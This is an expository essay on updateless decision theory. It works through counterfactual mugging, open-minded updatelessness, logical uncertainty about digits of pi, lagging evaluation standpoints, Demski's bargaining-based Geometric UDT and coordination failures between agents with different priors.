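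## How far learning should move the standpoint of evaluation

An accurate posterior doesn't protect an updateless agent from a bad prior. She may predict very well and still choose badly, because she ranks her policies by what she believed at the start. In counterfactual mugging, if her prior probability of heads was *h*, the policy of paying when asked is worth

*h* × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100.

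This is positive only if *h* is more than 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

Suppose she thought heads and tails equally likely, but a friend had tested the coin and found that it lands heads about once in a thousand tosses. Paying is worth $4,950 by her prior and −$89.90 by his. After the toss, he tells her about his tests, so they now agree about the coin's bias and how it landed. Whether she should still pay depends on whether his news changes only her posterior or also her standpoint of evaluation.

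The answer may depend on what kind of thing she learns. Her friend's report is an observation, and her prior presumably allowed for biased coins. She might instead become aware of a possibility that her prior left out, or work out a mathematical fact that she could have known from the start if she had thought for long enough.

### Evidence that the prior allowed for

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe a counterfactual mugging in which Omega lets you watch some practice tosses before the toss that counts. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely. Suppose the stakes are Nesov's and you watch 100 practice tosses, which all land tails. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 1/102, just under the threshold. The coin lands tails again, and Omega asks for your $100.

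Whether you should pay depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If it considers only what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw, your response to 100 tails affects your payoff only in histories that begin with 100 tails. Heads is rare in those histories, so the best policy under the prior is to refuse. But Omega might consider what you would do after every sequence of tosses you could have seen, and pay out with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. Your willingness to pay after 100 tails then slightly raises your expected payoff whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the practice tosses showed. In that case, the best policy is to pay regardless of the evidence.

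So an agent with a sound prior doesn't need to change her standpoint when she gets evidence. Her posterior changes, and her policy already specifies how far her choice should follow it. If she also conditionalized her standpoint on the practice tosses, she would gain nothing when Omega considers only what she saw, and she would lose money on average when it considers everything she might have seen. Yudkowsky describes learning in general, for an updateless agent, as reacting to new information the way her past self would have wanted.

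### A prior with nonsense in it

All this takes the prior for granted. Demski imagines an agent whose prior assigns a 50 per cent chance to her living on Lizard World instead of Earth. The lizards value updateful choice for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the best policy under this prior is to refuse. The agent therefore turns Omega down even if she has lived on Earth for years and is certain that no lizard will ever pay her. If the prior chance of Lizard World were only one in a million, a reward of $5 billion would still make refusing the best policy.

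No-mega, the predictor who rewards people for refusing Omega, had the same effect, but the chance of meeting No-mega was part of that puzzle. The lizards are just a mistake that the agent never corrects. An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, which will contain many worlds like the lizards'.

Some commenters replied that for every world that rewards a policy there may be another that punishes it, so the strange worlds could cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he doubts that everything cancels. Others pointed out that ordinary Bayesians face a similar problem. For example, a woman who thinks God will reward her after death for not eating apples may avoid apples all her life. Demski agrees, but thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents, because an updateful agent can at least drop Lizard World from her calculations once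 she sees that she is on Earth.

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, asks how far back an updateless agent's standpoint should go. On the strongest version of the view, she should honour every commitment she would have made at the earliest possible time. That time might be before she existed, since someone may have studied her design before deciding whether to build her. But she would then have known only what pure reason could tell her about the universe. Wyeth expects people with different but reasonable priors to come to agree as evidence comes in. An updateless agent can't rely on this convergence to correct her choices, because she keeps evaluating them by her original prior.

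Wyeth's alternative is an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make. Forum writers call the resulting agent "Son of EDT". It pays Omega if it expected such offers beforehand, which he thinks is all we can reasonably ask. In Nesov's version of the puzzle, where the agent has no warning, it keeps the $100 and so gives up the gain that updateless evaluation was meant to provide.

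Wyeth admits that his agent could make the same kind of permanent error. If it is free to rewrite itself, it might do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. He answers that nobody should give a new agent the ability to rewrite itself. That is sensible, but defenders of updateless evaluation can similarly choose a prior from a time when the agent already knew the basic facts about its world. Wyeth also acknowledges that someone might construct a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge them.

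### Becoming aware of a new possibility

Conditionalization can't correct a prior that left something out, because the missing possibility has no probability to raise or lower. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, give the example of someone who discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game. They call an agent closed-minded if she ignores such discoveries and sticks to her plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior she should have started with had she been aware of the new possibility. She then follows the best policy under that prior that is consistent with what she has already done.

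She doesn't update this revised prior on her other evidence. Suppose the person facing Omega had never heard of coins with tails on both sides. When she learns that they exist, she asks what probability she should have given such a coin before the toss. If her answer is below about 98 per cent, the prior probability of heads is still above 1/101, so she pays even though she knows the coin landed tails.

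It isn't obvious how she should arrive at her answer. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, says that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how to respond to becoming aware of new possibilities. He argues that rationality constrains this second kind of response much less tightly. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. Suppose a doctor was 60 per cent confident that a patient had flu and 40 per cent confident that he had a cold. If she hears of a new virus and gives it 20 per cent, her confidence in flu falls to 48 per cent and her confidence in a cold to 32. The rule doesn't determine how much confidence she should give the virus. Macé and colleagues point out that critics also think the rule fails when the discovery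 affects how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other, as it would if the doctor had just found out that flu vaccines exist.

Macé and colleagues illustrate open-mindedness with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Alice plays an opponent who moves first and predicts her perfectly. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. She reasons that if her policy is to dare whatever he does, he will foresee this and swerve, so she adopts it. Then she sees him dare, which she had thought impossible. It occurs to her that some opponents might be crazy and dare whatever they predict.

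A closed-minded Alice dares and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks how likely a crazy opponent was before the game began.

| Prior chance of a crazy opponent | Always dare | Swerve if he dares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 20% | −2 | −1 |

She should swerve if the chance was above 10 per cent. If it was lower, she should still dare, even though she can be certain that she is about to crash, because a normal opponent would have foreseen her policy and swerved. Open-mindedness therefore improves her prior and leaves her just as updateless.

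It can also make her easy to exploit. If a normal opponent knows that seeing him dare will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he dares. She then gets −1, even though he would have swerved if she were closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best policy under her revised prior. They would accept some exploitation to follow that policy. They also allow that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make herself closed-minded, for instance because other agents would find a fixed policy easier to predict.

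### The trillionth digit of pi

Now suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, and treats odd as tails and even as heads. You have no idea which it is, so you give each a probability of one half, and the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. Then you calculate the digit and find that it is odd.

The axioms of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. A reasoner who satisfied them would have known the digit from the start, so she would keep the $100 even if she decided by her prior. Only someone with limited time to think can be updateless about pi, and she has to decide how much mathematics her standpoint should include. Wyeth is especially critical of Dai's approach because it evaluates policies by an agent's early beliefs about mathematics as well as about the world. An agent might then follow a stupid strategy forever "simply because it at one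 point was wrong about math".

One proposal from forum discussions is to let the standpoint take in every calculation but no observations. Someone who followed this rule would pay Omega after a coin toss and refuse after working out the digit. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto objects that there is no sharp line between calculating and observing. (If you read the digit off a calculator's screen, which have you done?)

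The rule also loses in problems other than strange bets about pi. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a much weaker reasoner than you, so you can simulate it and work out whether the million is there before you choose. If you rank your options with that knowledge, you take both boxes, and even a weak predictor can predict this and leave the opaque box empty. You would do better to choose your policy before you run the simulation.

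In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) suggests a compromise that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the algorithm briefly and chooses a policy using the resulting rough probabilities. It then runs the algorithm for longer and uses the better probabilities to carry out the policy. If it can run the algorithm for *n* steps in total, it might choose the policy after log *n* steps. With base-2 logarithms, that is about 20 steps out of a million, or 40 out of a trillion.

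This agent takes one box from the weak predictor if the predictor has time to reproduce the early stage. It also pays Omega if the digit is too hard to compute in the early stage. An agent with enough computing power would know the digit before it chose a policy, and would refuse to pay. If the early stage grows more slowly, the agent pays in more cases but takes longer to start making sensible choices. Demski calls this a real trade-off and offers no principle for how fast the early stage should grow.

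The agent can't avoid the problem by choosing its policy at the beginning. Demski and colleagues call the starting beliefs of such an agent "terrible", because they can be almost anything until it has had time to think. Ideally, the agent would act as if it had updated on a calculation whenever doing so helped it, like the person watching Omega's practice tosses. Demski and colleagues have conjectures about what its early beliefs would have to be like for this to work, but no proof.

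### A standpoint that lags behind

The term "open-minded" now covers more than growth of awareness. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in 2026, applies it to theories that allow some changes to the probabilities used for evaluation without fully updating on evidence. This broader use is largely due to Demski, who defended the idea in 2024 and applied it to everything an agent learns.

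Demski imagines that Omega comes back every week, forever, with the same offer about the same coin toss. Under the original prior, each payment is worth as much as the first. After 100 weeks, the updateless agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch she has always known isn't real, and she plans to keep paying. Demski expects readers to feel foolish at this point, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Several readers didn't, and saw no difference between this and a single mugging with a recurring payment. He conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already agree with him.

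He uses it to introduce two conditions on learning. Let P₀ be the original prior and Pₙ that prior conditioned on everything the agent has learned by time *n*. An agent satisfies "Learning-UDT" if, for every *n*, there comes a time after which all its choices are best under Pₙ. The same actions must therefore eventually be best under all these distributions. This is impossible if Omega keeps coming back, because paying is always best under P₀ and refusing is always best under any distribution conditioned on the toss. The condition therefore suits only agents whose priors don't link branches in this way forever. Demski compares this restriction to a standard assumption in learning theory, that the world contains no inescapable traps. Without that assumption, an agent can't safely explore.

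"Eventual Learning" moves the standpoint itself. At time *t*, the agent ranks policies by the distribution P at time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) may lag far behind *t* but must grow without limit. Suppose the standpoint advances by one week for every ten that pass. If the agent learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails, her standpoint reflects this only in week 10. She pays Omega $900 over nine weeks and then stops. Had the coin landed heads, she would have received $90,000 over the same period. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, her standpoint would predate each toss, so she would always pay.

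This agent needs posteriors even if she never makes a prediction, because today's posterior will be her standpoint later. But Eventual Learning doesn't determine how long the lag should be, since an agent with no lag, who is simply updateful, also satisfies it. Demski uses the condition mainly to show that updateless agents can fail to learn, and he doesn't insist that every rational agent meet it.

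An agent with a lagging standpoint is dynamically inconsistent. In week 1, she would like to bind herself to pay forever, but in week 10 she stops paying. Demski imagines a critic who says this gives her a reason to make herself fully updateless. He replied in 2024 that nobody had shown that an agent following updateless decision theory would choose to keep it either, so the theory's reflective consistency was only a conjecture.

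Demski and colleagues have since proved some results of this kind. They assume that outcomes depend only on what an agent does, not on how it thinks. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. Their results for agents that choose one response at a time need stronger assumptions. One is that the agent can estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

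A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay doubted that such assumptions hold in practice. A person who programs an AI system probably decides much as other people do, but a thousand years later the system might decide much as other superintelligent systems do. The person might not want the system's later choices to depend on connections that her own choice lacks. Demski accepts that the proofs need an assumption to exclude this case. The theorems also rank policies by the agent's own prior, so they can't show that a prior that gives lizards a lot of weight is worth keeping.

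### Letting hypotheses bargain

Demski wants the standpoint to move for a practical reason. Designers might want a powerful AI system to serve human values but be unable to say exactly what those values are. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) imagines that they have narrowed the possibilities to two. Either humans value only rainbows, and a universe full of them is worth 100, or humans value only puppies, which are harder to make, and a universe full of them is worth 90. The designers think these equally likely, and the system will find out which is true within seconds of being switched on.

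| Policy | Expected value if each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Expected value if each cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the updateless system learns what humans value and provides it. The right-hand column is for "nosy" hypotheses. A nosy puppy hypothesis counts puppies as good even in the world where humans value rainbows. The best policy under the prior is then to make rainbows whatever happens. A system that follows this policy will fill the universe with rainbows even if it knows that humans value only puppies.

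Demski proposes that the system treat its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, it does what an updateful agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback. In the rainbow case, more rainbows mean fewer puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, and the system makes whatever humans turn out to value. One commenter objected that if both hypotheses are nosy, the system should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds describe what we value, but not if we definitely value only one of the two and the odds describe our ignorance of which.

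In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice depends on which hypotheses count as separate parties in the bargaining. If heads and tails are separate parties, tails loses $100 when the agent pays and gets nothing in return, so the agent refuses, as though its prior had given heads no more than 1/101. If a fair coin counts as a single hypothesis, there are no separate parties to bargain, and the agent pays. Demski has since suggested separating hypotheses only where the agent is unsure what it ought to care about, so the outcomes of an ordinary coin toss would not be separated. Another difficulty is that two directly opposed hypotheses can block every improvement, because whatever helps one hurts the other.

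A less demanding fallback allows a compromise even between your interests after heads and your interests after tails. In an example from Demski's 2024 essay, you have $500, Omega visits five times, and both sides get nothing if they can't agree. You want to maximize the product of what you end up with after heads and after tails. Paying twice leaves you with $300 after tails and $20,500 after heads. Paying a third time would leave you with $200 and $30,500, whose product is slightly smaller, so you stop at two.

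### When agents start from different priors

A standpoint that suits one agent may lead to disaster when that agent meets another. Soto argues that updateless agents with different priors will adopt different policies and fail to coordinate. Suppose two drivers with Alice's payoffs must each decide in advance whether to commit to daring. If *q* is the chance that the other driver has committed too, committing is worth −10*q*, and giving way is worth −1. If each thinks the other only 5 per cent likely to commit, both commit and they crash, even though each has a perfectly accurate posterior about the other just before the crash.

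The drivers could have tried to learn more about each other first, but a driver who waits and lets her choice depend on what she learns gives the other a reason to commit before she does. Soto sees this trade-off in letting actions depend on information, and thinks no rule for settling it works for every prior.

Soto argues that coordination may get harder as agents get cleverer, just as beating a copy of yourself at Go doesn't get easier as you improve. Some people expect superintelligent agents to be clever enough to coordinate anyway, but he thinks it less likely than not that most of them would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily. He leaves open whether updateful agents might outlast updateless ones. Updateful agents don't stake everything on their priors, but other agents might exploit them and take most of what they have.

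Open-mindedness would help a driver who had never considered that the other driver might commit, because she could revise her prior when the idea occurred to her. It wouldn't help a driver who had already considered the possibility and thought it unlikely. A standpoint that lags behind the evidence would eventually correct her, but not in time if the lag is longer than the drive.

Soto also doubts that Eventual Learning escapes the trade-off, because an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe. Demski answers that the agent can accept Omega's weekly offer some of the time, and so get part of the gain without losing too much in any one branch. Soto accepts this as a compromise, but points out that the agent still has to choose each week between the benefits of updating and those of not updating. An agent with a ten-week lag ends up $900 poorer than one that updated at once. Had the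 coin landed heads, its winnings would have stopped at $90,000, while an agent that never updated would have gone on collecting $10,000 a week.
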